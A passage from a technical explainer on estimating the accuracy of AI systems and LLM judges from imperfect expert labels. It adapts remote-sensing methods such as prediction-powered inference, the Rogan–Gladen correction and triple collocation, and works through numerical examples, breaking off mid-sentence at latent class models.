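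In the consensus method, the experts mark items independently and then discuss only those on which they differ. Many land-cover teams use it because it concentrates effort on the hard cases. However, a senior clinician may simply win the argument, so the evaluator should keep the original marks. The evaluator also needs them to measure how much the experts vary, and should include that variation in the reported uncertainty. When the budget is tight, it is enough for several experts to mark a random part of the sample.

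Tyukavina and colleagues advise against removing the doubtful items. Even so, their document reports an accuracy of about 71% for a series of global land-cover maps using only points where the interpreter was certain and a single class covered more than 90% of the area. The accuracy over all land is probably lower, because mixed and doubtful places are also harder to map.

### Items with more than one acceptable mark

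Even careful experts disagree on some items because the marking criterion allows more than one reasonable rating. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this rating indeterminacy. Most evaluations require people to choose a single rating even when they find two acceptable. A person and a model judge may then choose different ones, and the model appears wrong even though its rating was also acceptable.

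Suppose 30 of 100 answers could reasonably pass or fail for completeness. When forced to choose, the clinicians tend to pass them, while a strict judge fails them all. The judge could lose up to 30 percentage points of agreement even if all its verdicts were defensible. A second judge that also tends to pass these answers could agree with the clinicians more often overall while making more real mistakes on the other 70.

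Guerdan and colleagues instead ask raters to select every rating they consider reasonable. In their tests of nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks, the judges selected by the usual method performed up to 31% worse than those selected using these sets of ratings.

Land-cover interpreters can also record a second choice, but Tyukavina and colleagues warn against using it to reduce the number of disagreements with the map. Land-cover classes are supposed to exclude one another, so a second choice usually means the interpreter could not tell which class was present, and accepting both would hide real errors. The warning is less suited to questions such as whether an answer is "complete", which may have no single correct verdict.

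Evaluators can often find out why experts disagree by having them discuss the item. If one clinician points to a guideline and the other changes their mind, the item had a right answer. If they understand each other and still disagree, the criterion is probably too vague. The evaluator can then accept both verdicts or tighten the criterion, for example by stating that a complete answer must include the dose.

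### What can serve as ground truth for AI

Tyukavina and colleagues avoid the term "ground truth" because all reference data, including field surveys, contain errors. AI evaluators have references closer to the truth than any available for forests, but only for certain tasks.

| Reference | What it settles | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Program tests | Whether code gives the expected output for the tested inputs | Other inputs, or tests that expect the wrong output |
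| Machine-checked proof | Whether a conclusion follows from its premises | The formal statement may differ from the question asked |
| Later outcome | What actually happened | It may arrive late, or only for some cases |
| Expert verdict | Whether qualified people accept the answer | Shared gaps in knowledge, different standards, fatigue |

Program tests are quick and repeatable, and a correct program will normally pass well-written ones. A faulty program can also pass if the tests never reach the fault, so the tests' specificity depends on how thorough they are. If a language model wrote the tests, it may have misread the task in the same way as the system under test, so the tests are no longer an independent reference.

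A proof checker verifies every step of a proof, so an accepted proof is correct. A person then only has to confirm that the formal statement means what the original question meant, which is usually much less work than checking the proof.

Later outcomes can serve as trusted labels for forecasts, such as those in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, and for some diagnoses. But they may be recorded for only some cases. If doctors order a biopsy only when they suspect cancer, the cancers nobody suspected will be missing from the data, and a system that misses the same ones will look more accurate than it is.

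One evaluation can combine these references. For the medical answers, a pharmacist could check doses against current official guidance, and laboratory results could confirm or rule out some diagnoses. Clinicians would then have more time for questions of judgement, such as whether to send a patient to hospital.

### When the system is better than the experts

Reference labels should be more accurate than the system they check, but this is not guaranteed even in Earth observation. Niro et al. pointed out in Eos that cheap portable sensors on the ground may be much less accurate than satellite instruments.

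Suppose a system is right on 97% of yes/no medical questions and the clinicians on 93%, with independent errors. Scored against the clinicians' answers, the system will get about 90%, and a perfect system would get only 93%. When the system and the clinicians disagree, the clinicians will be wrong about 71% of the time.

With better working conditions, experts may again be more accurate than the AI system, much as a person who studies each point closely can label a satellite image more accurately than a classifier. Clinicians could have an hour for each case instead of five minutes, with access to the literature and to specialists. It also helps to have experts check answers that are easier to verify than to produce. A clinician who would not have thought of a rare diagnosis may be able to confirm it once the system has named it and listed the tests that would prove it.

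Alternatively, a panel can review the disagreements between the system and the clinicians without knowing which answer came from the system. Each disagreement already counts against the system, so reviewing only these can raise its score but never lower it. The panel should also review a random sample of the answers on which they agreed, because both may be wrong.

If no better reference is available, an evaluator can still use the experts' labels to rank two systems that outperform the experts, provided that the errors are independent, as in Radoux and Bogaert's simulated maps. In the example above, a second system that was right 99% of the time would score 92.1%, compared with 90.4% for the first. With enough questions, the evaluator could tell which system was better, but could not work out either system's true accuracy without knowing how often the experts were wrong.

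## Correcting the score with the trusted sample

If clinicians accept 60% of a random sample of a system's answers, about 60% of all its answers are probably right. An evaluator who also has the judge's verdicts on thousands of answers can use them to make this estimate more precise. The gain depends on how good the judge is, and some ways of combining the two sets of labels give a less precise estimate than the clinicians' marks alone.

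### Why mapmakers do not count pixels

Tyukavina and colleagues recommend estimating a country's forest area from a probability sample of reference labels, rather than by counting the forest pixels on a map. A pixel count includes land that the map wrongly labels as forest and leaves out forest that it labels as something else. The map is still useful for reducing the standard error, the typical size of an estimate's random error.

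Even an accurate map can give a bad count. Lu, Kluger and colleagues (2024), in *Regression coefficient estimation from remote sensing maps*, simulated this with a crop map of Iowa, treating its figure of 35% maize as the truth. They damaged copies of the map by relabelling 40% of the locations at random. In one copy, all the relabelled locations became "not maize". That copy was 86% accurate, but counting its pixels gave only 21% maize. Estimates that combined the damaged map with 100 correct labels stayed centred on 35%. They also cite a real case in which people labelled high-resolution images of the world's drylands and found 40 to 47% more forest than earlier maps had shown.

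In an AI evaluation, the judge's pass rate corresponds to the pixel count. Researchers often call the correction "debiasing" the judge, just as mapmakers used to speak of "error-adjusted" areas. Tyukavina and colleagues want to drop "error-adjusted" because it suggests that the map's values are built into the estimate. The estimate comes from the reference labels, and mapmakers could make one without a map.

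Some mapmakers want the pixel count itself to be right, so they produce several versions of a map and choose the one that matches the area estimated from the sample. Researchers have done this for wetlands in the Congo and soybeans in the United States. The errors in such a map cancel out over the whole region, but some pixels are still misclassified. An AI developer could likewise adjust a judge's pass mark until its pass rate matched the clinicians'. The score would be right for that system on those questions, but could be wrong for another system.

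### How a map makes the estimate more precise

A model-assisted estimator combines a random reference sample with cheaper data that cover the whole population, such as a map. Its simplest version is post-stratification, in which the mapmaker sorts the sample by map class after collecting it, makes a separate estimate for each class, and weights the estimates by the classes' mapped areas.

The same method works for the 2,000 medical answers, of which the judge passed 1,400. Suppose the system answers 400 more questions, drawn at random from the same source, and both the clinicians and the judge mark the answers.

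| | Clinicians: right | Clinicians: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 216 | 64 | 280 |
| Judge rejects | 24 | 96 | 120 |
| Total | 240 | 160 | 400 |

Of the answers the judge passed, 77.1% were right, and of those it rejected, 20% were right. Applying these shares to the 2,000 answers gives about 1,080 right answers among the 1,400 passes and 120 among the 600 rejections. The estimate is therefore 1,200 out of 2,000, or 60%, compared with the judge's 70%.

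Two other versions use a formula that makes the judge's contribution easier to see:

estimate = clinicians' pass rate + λ × (judge's pass rate on the large set − judge's pass rate on the trusted sample)

The term in brackets shows whether the trusted sample was typical. If the judge passes a larger share of answers in the large set than in the trusted sample, the trusted sample probably happened to contain too many wrong answers, so the formula raises the clinicians' figure. The slope λ (lambda) sets how much the figure changes.

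The difference estimator fixes the slope in advance, usually at 1, while the regression estimator fits it to the trusted sample. For pass-or-fail verdicts, the fitted slope is the difference between the two shares above, 77.1% minus 20%, or about 0.57. Tyukavina and colleagues note that the difference estimator is unbiased at any sample size but usually has a larger standard error than the regression estimator. The regression estimator is slightly biased, which could matter in a small sample, but the bias shrinks as the sample grows.

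The gains in precision can be large. The protocol describes a study that combined detailed labels for sampled blocks of land with coarser maps of the whole region. For tree-cover loss in Peru, the standard error was 9.1% without the maps and 5.1% with them. For wheat in the Pakistani province of Punjab, adding the maps reduced it from 9.0% to 3.6%. Sampling alone would have needed about three times as many blocks in Peru and six times as many in Punjab to reach the same precision.

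A poor map adds little precision to a model-assisted estimate but does not bias it, because the random sample corrects for the map's errors. The clinicians' marks have to be right, though, because the protocol's area formulas assume that errors in the reference labels are negligible, and none of the methods below corrects a mistake that the clinicians share.

### Prediction-powered inference

Machine-learning researchers derived the same formula in a different way. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) proposed a general method, known as PPI, for combining a few trusted labels with many machine predictions. To estimate an average, PPI takes the judge's pass rate on the large set and subtracts the amount by which the judge overstated the pass rate on the trusted sample. In the example, this is 70% − (70% − 60%) = 60%.

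Rearranging the terms gives the difference estimator with a slope of 1. Lu and colleagues point out that PPI for an average "coincides precisely" with an estimator already studied in remote sensing. One of PPI's first examples was a mapping problem, estimating deforestation in the Amazon from satellite predictions and 200 labelled points.

*PPI++* (2023) chooses the slope that gives the smallest standard error, as the regression estimator does, but its slope is a little lower because the judge's pass rate on the large set is an estimate from a limited number of answers. In the medical example, multiplying the fitted slope of 0.57 by 2,000/2,400 gives 0.48. On the Amazon data, tuning the slope made almost no difference because the predictions were very accurate. Most AI judges are less accurate, so tuning matters more for them.

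Lu and colleagues compared the mapping methods with PPI on a deforestation map of the Brazilian Amazon with 4.4 billion pixels and 1,386 labelled points. All the methods gave estimates of between 5 and 6% for the share of the area cleared from 2000 to 2015. They measured precision by effective sample size, the number of labels that would give the same precision without a map. With a simple random sample, post-stratification multiplied this number by 1.9 and PPI multiplied it by 1.8. Stratified sampling multiplied it by about 2.4, using strata from a different map that divided the Amazon by how its forest had changed. Adding PPI to that design brought no clear further gain. The plain pixel count from the deforestation map was also about right, but nobody could have known that without the labels.

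More flexible corrections can do slightly better. *Prediction-Augmented Trees for Reliable Statistical Inference* (2025) uses a decision tree to let the correction differ between groups of items. On Amazon deforestation data with 800 labels, its intervals were 9% narrower than those of PPI++, about the same improvement as adding a fifth more labels. For judges that give ratings from 1 to 5, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that estimating the average true quality separately for each rating can be more precise than fitting a straight line.

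### The Rogan–Gladen correction

The Rogan–Gladen correction works backwards from the judge's score. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues recommend it for AI judges.

The observed-rate formula gives the pass rate p that a judge with known error rates will report for a system of true accuracy θ. Since J = q0 + q1 − 1, the formula can be written as p = θJ + (1 − q0). Solving for θ gives the correction:

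θ = (p + q0 − 1) / J

In the trusted sample, the judge passed 216 of the 240 right answers and rejected 96 of the 160 wrong ones, so its sensitivity is 0.90, its specificity is 0.60 and its J is 0.50. The corrected score is (0.70 + 0.60 − 1) / 0.50, or 60%.

Dividing by J restores the part of the signal that the judge loses, but also magnifies every random error in the numbers above it. Lee and colleagues give the variance, which is the square of the standard error:

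variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ² × q1(1 − q1)/m1] / J²

Here n is the number of answers that only the judge marked, and m0 and m1 are the numbers of wrong and right answers in the trusted sample. The three terms in the square brackets come from the pass rate, the specificity and the sensitivity:

1. The pass rate contributes 0.70 × 0.30 / 2,000 = 0.000105.
2. The specificity contributes 0.16 × 0.24 / 160 = 0.000240.
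3. The sensitivity contributes 0.36 × 0.09 / 240 = 0.000135.

They add up to 0.00048. Dividing by J², which is 0.25, gives 0.00192, and the square root of that is the standard error, 0.044, or 4.4 percentage points. With unlimited judge-only answers the first term would vanish, but the standard error would still be 3.9 points.

The correction is especially fragile when the behaviour is rare. The safety judge in the earlier example had a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90%, and it flagged 10.85% of conversations. From those figures, the correction recovers the true misbehaviour rate of 1%. If the evaluator had measured the specificity as 91%, the corrected rate would be 2.2%. At 89%, it would be slightly below zero.

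### What the judge's labels were worth

For the medical answers, all the methods can be written in the same form as the regression estimator. Fiedler shows that the Rogan–Gladen correction is this formula with a slope of 1/J, which is 2 here. Ignoring the judge is equivalent to setting the slope to 0.

The judge passed 70% of the answers in both the large set and the trusted sample, so the term in brackets is zero and every method gives 60%. The estimates would differ if, for instance, the judge had passed 72% of the 2,000 answers.

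| Method | Slope λ | Estimate | Standard error, in points | Estimate if the judge had passed 72% of the 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 0 | 60% | 2.4 | 60% |
| PPI++ | 0.48 | 60% | 2.1 | 61% |
| PPI | 1 | 60% | 2.5 | 62% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 2 | 60% | 4.4 | 64% |

The standard errors follow from a variance formula that Chen and colleagues give for any fixed slope. With m trusted answers, it can be written as:

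variance = θ(1 − θ)/m + λ² × p(1 − p) × (1/n + 1/m) − 2λ × θ(1 − θ) × J/m

The first term is the variance of the clinicians' own estimate. The second is the noise that the judge's verdicts bring in, and the third is what they take away by showing how typical the trusted sample was. With the numbers of the example, this becomes:

variance = 0.0006 + 0.00063λ² − 0.0006λ

At a slope of 0, the variance is 0.0006 and the standard error is 2.4 points. A slope of 0.476 gives the lowest variance, 0.000457, and a standard error of 2.1 points. At a slope of 1, the noise slightly outweighs the benefit. A slope of 2 again gives a variance of 0.00192.

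Clinicians working alone would have to mark about 525 answers to match the precision of PPI++, since 0.24 / 525 = 0.000457. The judge's 2,000 verdicts therefore replaced about 125 clinician marks, or one for every 16 verdicts. At the earlier rate of 65 hours for 300 answers, that saves the clinicians about 27 hours. Running the judge on a million more answers would add little, because the effective sample size with this judge can never exceed 560.

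Rogan–Gladen does badly here because it uses the trusted sample only to measure the judge's errors. It doesn't use the fact that 60% of that random sample was right.

Chen and colleagues proved that this order holds in general for large samples, with PPI++ the most precise of the three methods that use the judge, followed by PPI and then Rogan–Gladen. Rogan–Gladen is as precise as PPI only if the judge is perfect. In simulations with 2,000 items and judges of 60 to 80% sensitivity and specificity, PPI++ intervals were typically 35 to 55% narrower than PPI's. When sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++.

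They also tested the methods on human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. They estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three rivals, using verdicts from GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 as the judge and human votes on a random 10% of the comparisons. The 90% intervals from PPI++ contained the true figure about as often as they should and were 27 to 30 points wide. Rogan–Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, so they gave almost no information about the true figure. In some cases, intervals from the judge's raw verdicts missed the true figure in all 1,000 random splits of the data.

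The comparison leaves out the simplest method, which is to use only the 41 to 49 human votes. By the usual formula, those votes alone would have given intervals about 23 to 26 points wide, so the judges seem to have added nothing useful. This is not surprising, since their J was only 0.14 to 0.46.

Lee and colleagues view Rogan–Gladen more favourably, and their simulations show that it removes the bias. With 200 trusted answers, the method's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time at every level of accuracy. On older Chatbot Arena data, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the intervals for six models contained the true win rate in 95 to 99% of trials and were 18 to 27 points wide.

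They also worked out when this correction beats human labels alone, assuming an unlimited supply of answers scored only by the judge. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85%. When both are 90%, the correction helps for systems whose true accuracy is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, which they regard as an easier task.

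### When the trusted sample has a different mix of answers

Rogan–Gladen has one advantage, which is that it needs only the judge's sensitivity and specificity to be the same in the trusted sample and the large set. PPI, PPI++ and the clinicians' own average all require the share of right answers to be the same in both, apart from chance.

Suppose a hospital's clinicians have already marked 400 answers, but to harder questions, and the system got only 40% of them right. The judge still passes 90% of right answers and rejects 60% of wrong ones, so it passed 60% of these answers. On the 2,000 ordinary questions, the system is still 60% accurate and the judge still passes 70%. Rogan–Gladen gives the correct 60%, while PPI gives 50%, PPI++ about 44%, and the clinicians' marks alone 40%.

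Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations that held the test accuracy at 50% and varied the accuracy in the trusted sample from 25% to 75%. They argue that such mismatches are common because teams collect expert labels once and keep them while new test data arrive. However, the remedy relies on the judge's error rates staying the same when the questions change. Harder questions probably produce subtler mistakes, which a judge is more likely to miss.

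An evaluator who can draw the trusted sample at random from the answers being scored should do so and use PPI++ or post-stratification. Rogan–Gladen is for cases where the only trusted labels come from elsewhere and there is evidence that the judge makes the same errors there.

### Borrowing a correction from another system

An evaluator may be tempted to reuse trusted labels from a previous evaluation instead of collecting a new sample. If clinicians have measured the judge's sensitivity and specificity on one system's answers, the evaluator could apply the same figures to the next system.

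Suppose a second system is also 60% accurate, but its mistakes are easier to spot, so the judge's specificity on its answers is 80% instead of 60%. The judge passes 62% of the system's answers, with 54% being right answers and 8% being wrong ones. Correcting this score with the judge's error rates on the first system gives (0.62 + 0.60 − 1) / 0.50, or 44%.

The raw score of 62% was only two points off, but the corrected score was sixteen points off. The correction also doubled the false gap between the two systems, from 8 points (70% and 62%) to 16 (60% and 44%), because it divides the raw gap by J. The raw scores differed because the second system's mistakes were more obvious, so the judge caught more of them.

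Fiedler gives the size of the error when system A borrows its correction from system B:

error = [θ × (difference in sensitivity) − (1 − θ) × (difference in specificity)] / J

Here θ is A's true accuracy, J is the judge's value for B, and the differences are A's figures minus B's. In the example, the error is −0.40 × 0.20 / 0.50, or −16 points. PPI++ does not avoid this error. Fiedler shows that if PPI++ borrows labels from another system and has to allow for a different accuracy, its slope must be 1/J, which makes it the same as Rogan–Gladen.

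Fiedler's biology test on MMLU-Pro shows how bad the result can be with real models. Gemma 3's true lead over Qwen 2.5 was 4.8 points, but the raw verdicts did not show it. Fiedler treated Qwen as the established system, with trusted labels for a third of the questions, and Gemma as a new one with no trusted labels. The table gives Gemma's estimated lead in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

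| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan–Gladen, borrowed from Qwen | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate labels for each system | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++, separate labels for each system | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

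The borrowed correction made the wrong result worse, and its intervals still excluded zero. The two judges passed 98 to 99% of Qwen's right answers but only 75% of Gemma's. Because the correction assumed they recognised nearly all of Gemma's right answers, it put Gemma's accuracy at 24% with one judge and 42% with the other, compared with a true figure of 77%.

Using separate labels removed the false certainty, but Rogan–Gladen then gave intervals too wide to use, even with twice as many labels in total as the borrowed version. PPI++ used no more labels than the borrowed version and got the direction right, but it overestimated the lead, and one of its two intervals did not contain the true value. When Fiedler doubled the labels for PPI++, neither interval contained it.

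Chance probably explains much of this overestimate. Fiedler's published error rates imply that Gemma got 193 of the 239 questions in the trusted sample right and Qwen 163, a lead of nearly 13 points. Because the judges are so poor, PPI++ relies mostly on the trusted answers, and it could not use the judges' verdicts to detect that this sample happened to favour Gemma. A different random third of the questions might well have given a more accurate estimate.

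Fiedler advises checking the judge's J for each system, and the difference between them, before sharing a correction. The check gave a clear warning in biology, where J was 0.29 or 0.35 lower for Gemma than for Qwen, depending on the judge, and both intervals excluded zero. In mathematics, the intervals for the difference included zero, so sharing looked acceptable. However, the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 and 5.7 points behind when the two systems were nearly tied, and both intervals excluded a tie. PPI++ with separate labels put the gap at less than one point.

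Passing the check is therefore weak evidence. In the medical example, a five-point difference in specificity would shift a borrowed score by four points. With 160 wrong answers from each system, the standard error of that difference is also about five points, so the evaluator would usually miss it. The check also needs trusted labels for both systems, which removes much of the reason for borrowing, since the aim was to collect fewer of them.

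Raw scores sometimes look more accurate than they are because their errors cancel out. On law questions, Mistral Large greatly overrated both systems by about the same amount, so the raw gap of 2.5 points almost matched the true gap of 2.6. The errors might not have cancelled with another system in the comparison.

### How many labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out the most that any unbiased correction can save. The answer depends on ρ (rho), the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true marks across answers. Even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, the effective number of trusted labels grows by a factor of at most:

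1 / (1 − ρ²)

For pass-or-fail verdicts, ρ² = J² × θ(1 − θ) / [p(1 − p)]. In the medical example, ρ² is 0.29, so the largest possible factor is 1.4, which gives the limit of 560 answers.

Their main result is that if the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the system's answers, as may be the case with a new system, ρ² cannot exceed one half. The factor then cannot exceed two, so the judge can replace at most half of the expert labels.

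For example, if a system is right 90% of the time, a judge that marks 10% of its answers wrongly makes as many errors as the system does. The judge's verdicts then contain about as much noise as information about how often the system fails.

A judge can agree with experts on most answers without reducing the number of expert labels needed. Suppose a system is right 95% of the time, and a judge passes 95% of its answers at random. The judge agrees with the experts on about 90% of answers and gives the right average score, but its verdicts have zero correlation with which answers are right, so the evaluator needs as many expert labels as before.

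Dorner and colleagues also calculated the limit for real systems. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, leading models of 2024 judged by supplying the answer key. The factor stayed below two except when they judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, it never reached two. Earlier studies that their paper reviews rarely found gains above 50%. The limit depends on how the judge compares with the system it judges, and both have improved since then.

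The limit of two holds under particular conditions, and an evaluator may be able to change some of them:

- The judge must be no more accurate at marking than the system is at answering. If it makes a fraction ε (epsilon) as many mistakes as the system, the limit rises to 2/ε. The medical judge marks 22% of answers wrongly while the system gets 40% wrong, so its limit by this rule is about 3.6. Its actual factor of 1.4 shows how far below the limit a judge can fall.
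- The evaluator must choose the trusted answers by simple random sampling. Stratified sampling can do somewhat better, but in the paper's tests, adding a judge to a stratified sample of a leading system's answers rarely more than doubled its value.
- The verdicts must be pass or fail. If the judge gives a probability instead, a similar limit still applies to PPI++. In a test with Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, probabilities always helped, but the factor stayed below two for Claude 3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5. It rose slightly above two for Llama 3 70B, which was about 5% less accurate than the judge.

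A judge is most likely to replace many expert labels when the task is much easier to mark than to do. If a judge compares answers with a reliable key written by experts, and its sensitivity and specificity are 98%, the limit for a system that is 80% accurate is about 8.5. An estimate using 100 trusted labels could then be as precise as one based on 850 trusted labels alone. Without such a key, the judge has to be almost perfect. To replace nine out of ten expert labels for a 90% accurate system, it would have to mark more than 99% of the answers correctly, assuming that it wrongly passes as many answers as it wrongly rejects.

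## Estimating errors without trusted labels

Correcting a judge's score still takes a few hundred expert labels, so evaluators may want to do without experts. Several methods estimate the errors of data sets or judges using only how they agree and disagree with each other. Without trusted labels, these methods all rely on assumptions, usually that the errors are independent.

### Triple collocation

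Stoffelen (1998) introduced triple collocation for winds at sea in *Toward the true near-surface wind speed*. He compared winds from a satellite radar, buoys and ECMWF's forecasts, none of which had to be correct. "Collocation" means matching measurements of the same place and time.

Call the three data sets X, Y and Z, and the unknown truth T. Each value is a constant, plus a multiple of the truth, plus a random error:

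X = a + bT + e

Y and Z have their own constants, multiples and errors. The derivation uses covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. *Global soil moisture data fusion by Triple Collocation Analysis* writes out the covariance of two data sets in full:

Cov(X,Y) = b₁b₂Var(T) + b₁Cov(T,e₂) + b₂Cov(T,e₁) + Cov(e₁,e₂)

The two middle terms are zero if the errors do not depend on the truth. The last term is zero if the errors of X and Y are unrelated. Only b₁b₂Var(T) is then left, and the rest takes three steps:

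1. Multiply Cov(X,Y) by Cov(X,Z). This gives b₁²b₂b₃Var(T)².
2. Divide by Cov(Y,Z), which is b₂b₃Var(T). The result, b₁²Var(T), is the part of X's variance that comes from the truth.
3. Subtract this from the total variance of X. What remains is the error variance.

error variance of X = Var(X) − Cov(X,Y) × Cov(X,Z) / Cov(Y,Z)

Swapping the letters gives the formulas for Y and Z. They are correct only under these assumptions:

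- All three data sets describe the same quantity, at the same place and time.
- Each is linearly related to the truth.
- The size and direction of the errors do not depend on the truth. Loew and colleagues note that researchers rarely question this for soil moisture but often expect rainfall data to violate it.
- The errors of the three data sets are uncorrelated with one another.
- The variances of the truth and of the errors stay the same throughout the period.

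Loew and colleagues also list normally distributed errors, although the derivation above does not use them.

The method measures only random error. The constant a drops out of every variance and covariance, so a data set's estimated error is the same whether or not its values are always too high. The method would therefore not detect an AI judge that scores every answer five points too high.

### When two of the three share errors

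Suppose the truth has a variance of 4, the errors of X, Y and Z have variances of 1, 2 and 3, and all three data sets use the same scale. If the errors are independent, the total variances are 5, 6 and 7, and the covariance of each pair is 4. The estimated error variance of X is then 5 − (4 × 4)/4 = 1, which is correct.

If the errors of X and Y instead have a covariance of 1, Cov(X,Y) rises to 5 and nothing else changes. The estimate for X becomes 5 − (5 × 4)/4 = 0, and the estimate for Z becomes 7 − (4 × 4)/5 = 3.8.

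| Data set | True error variance | Estimate with independent errors | Estimate when X and Y share errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Y | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Z | 3 | 3 | 3.8 |

The formula treats whatever X and Y have in common as truth. X looks perfect, Y looks twice as good as it is, and Z looks worse because it lacks the error that X and Y share.

ERA5 would cause this problem in wind studies. *Distilling deep optical flow stereo methods to retrieve dense three-dimensional wind fields* (2026) applies triple collocation to winds from a new satellite method, the US weather agency's existing satellite winds, and balloon measurements. It leaves out ERA5 because ERA5 takes in both the balloon data and the agency's satellite winds, which would push ERA5's apparent error towards zero.

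According to the same study, an error shared by its two satellite sources would shift both estimates equally and so would not affect their ranking. This holds in the example, where X and Y are still one unit apart, but their ranking against Z is no longer reliable.

The study also sets negative error variances to zero and attributes them to small samples, but shared errors can cause them too. With a covariance of 1.2 instead of 1, the estimate for X would be −0.2. A negative value is therefore worth investigating before it is set to zero.

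### Three satellites that measure soil moisture

*Global-scale Evaluation of SMAP, SMOS and ASCAT Soil Moisture Products* (Chen, Crow and colleagues) compares three satellite products over two years. NASA's SMAP and ESA's SMOS record the microwaves that the ground gives off naturally, while ASCAT is a European radar. The team combined SMAP or SMOS with ASCAT and an ECMWF land-surface model, in grid cells 36 kilometres across. They first subtracted a 30-day moving average from each series, so the results show how well the products follow short-term changes rather than seasonal ones.

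They reported each product's correlation with the unknown truth, which is the square root of 1 − (error variance / total variance). The global averages were 0.76 for SMAP, 0.66 for SMOS and 0.63 for ASCAT. SMAP was significantly better than SMOS in 47% of the cells where they could compare the two, and significantly worse in 14%.

The team then tested the independence assumption at sites with ground measurements, which they used as a fourth data set to estimate the correlation between two satellites' errors. The median correlation was 0.19 for SMAP and ASCAT, and 0.15 for SMOS and ASCAT. Ignoring these shared errors had inflated the products' estimated correlations with the truth by 0.05 to 0.12 on average. The differences between the three products hardly changed because the estimates for all of them were inflated.

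This supports the ranking more than the individual figures. The check is mostly limited to the United States, where at least 227 of the 271 ground sites are. The SMOS algorithm also uses ECMWF temperature forecasts, so its errors may be related to those of the ECMWF model. Replacing that model with a NASA one gave similar results, but the NASA model has a comparable link to SMAP. The formula also does not work where two products' values move in opposite directions, so the team had to leave out those places, which may be where the products are worst.

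The precision of the estimates also depends on sample size. Zwieback, Scipal and colleagues (2012), in *Structural and statistical properties of the collocation technique for error characterization*, derived the sampling error for data sets that are already on the same scale. By their formula, the estimate of X's error variance, which is 1, would have a standard error of about 0.5 with 50 matched measurements, the minimum that Chen, Crow and colleagues accepted. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take 1,300 measurements.

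### The version for yes/no labels

Ordinary triple collocation fails when the labels are yes or no. Lyu, McColl and colleagues explain why in *Validation of the SMAP freeze/thaw product using categorical triple collocation*, using maps of frozen ground. The only possible errors in such a map are frozen ground labelled as thawed and thawed ground labelled as frozen. Each map's errors are therefore correlated with the truth, and so with the errors of the other maps.

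The categorical version needs a weaker assumption, known as conditional independence. Among the frozen places, one map's mistakes must be unrelated to another's, and the same must hold among the thawed places. For two AI judges whose verdicts are coded as 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the covariance is then:

Cov(judge 1, judge 2) = J₁ × J₂ × θ(1 − θ)

With three judges, the ratio from triple collocation gives J₁² × θ(1 − θ) for the first judge, where J₁ is that judge's Youden's J and θ is the share of answers that are right. Since θ(1 − θ) is the same for all three, the evaluator can rank the judges by J if each is better than chance, but can't calculate J itself because θ is unknown.

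Lyu and colleagues ranked the SMAP satellite, ground thermometers and a computer model at nine northern sites. The order varied between sites, but the satellite or the thermometers usually came first and the model usually came last. In an earlier study with the same method, the thermometers often came last. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to the earlier study's use of single stations to represent satellite pixels about 100 kilometres across. Their own study used 36-kilometre pixels and averaged several stations at most sites.

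Researchers also use the results as weights for merging maps. In *The applicability of categorical triple collocation in spatiotemporal two-dimensional merging*, Wang, Chai and colleagues (2026) combined three freeze/thaw products over China. When checked against six networks of ground stations, every merged map was more accurate than at least two of the three originals, but not necessarily more accurate than the best one.

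### Recovering accuracy from agreement

If each judge is equally accurate on right and wrong answers, three judges are enough to recover the accuracies themselves. Two judges with accuracies p₁ and p₂ agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

This can be rewritten as:

2 × agreement − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

Suppose judges A and B agree on 74% of answers, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. The left-hand side is then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. For judge A, (2p − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so 2p − 1 is 0.8 and A's accuracy is 90%. The same calculation gives 80% for B and 70% for C.

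Accuracies of 10, 20 and 30% would produce the same agreements, so the evaluator has to assume that the judges are mostly better than chance.

Shared errors are a more serious problem. With independent errors, B and C are both wrong on 6% of the answers. Suppose they are both wrong on 15%, while their individual accuracies stay the same. They now agree on 80% of answers, and the estimates change as follows:

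| Judge | True accuracy | Estimate with independent errors | Estimate when B and C share errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 75% |
| B | 80% | 80% | 97% |
| C | 70% | 70% | 82% |

A, the best judge, now appears to be the worst, so an evaluator who relied on these figures would pick B and discard A.

The assumption of equal accuracy on right and wrong answers is also unrealistic for many judges. The lenient judge in the study by Jain and colleagues passed 96% of the good feedback but caught only 25% of the bad. Three judges like it would agree on about 90% of items if their errors were conditionally independent. The formula would then put their accuracy at 95%, when it would actually be 91%.

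### Latent class models

A latent class model drops the assumption of equal accuracy. It treats the correct label of each item as a hidden class and estimates the judges' sensitivities and specificities together with the share of right answers. A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published the best-known version in 1979. A common way to fit it is as follows:

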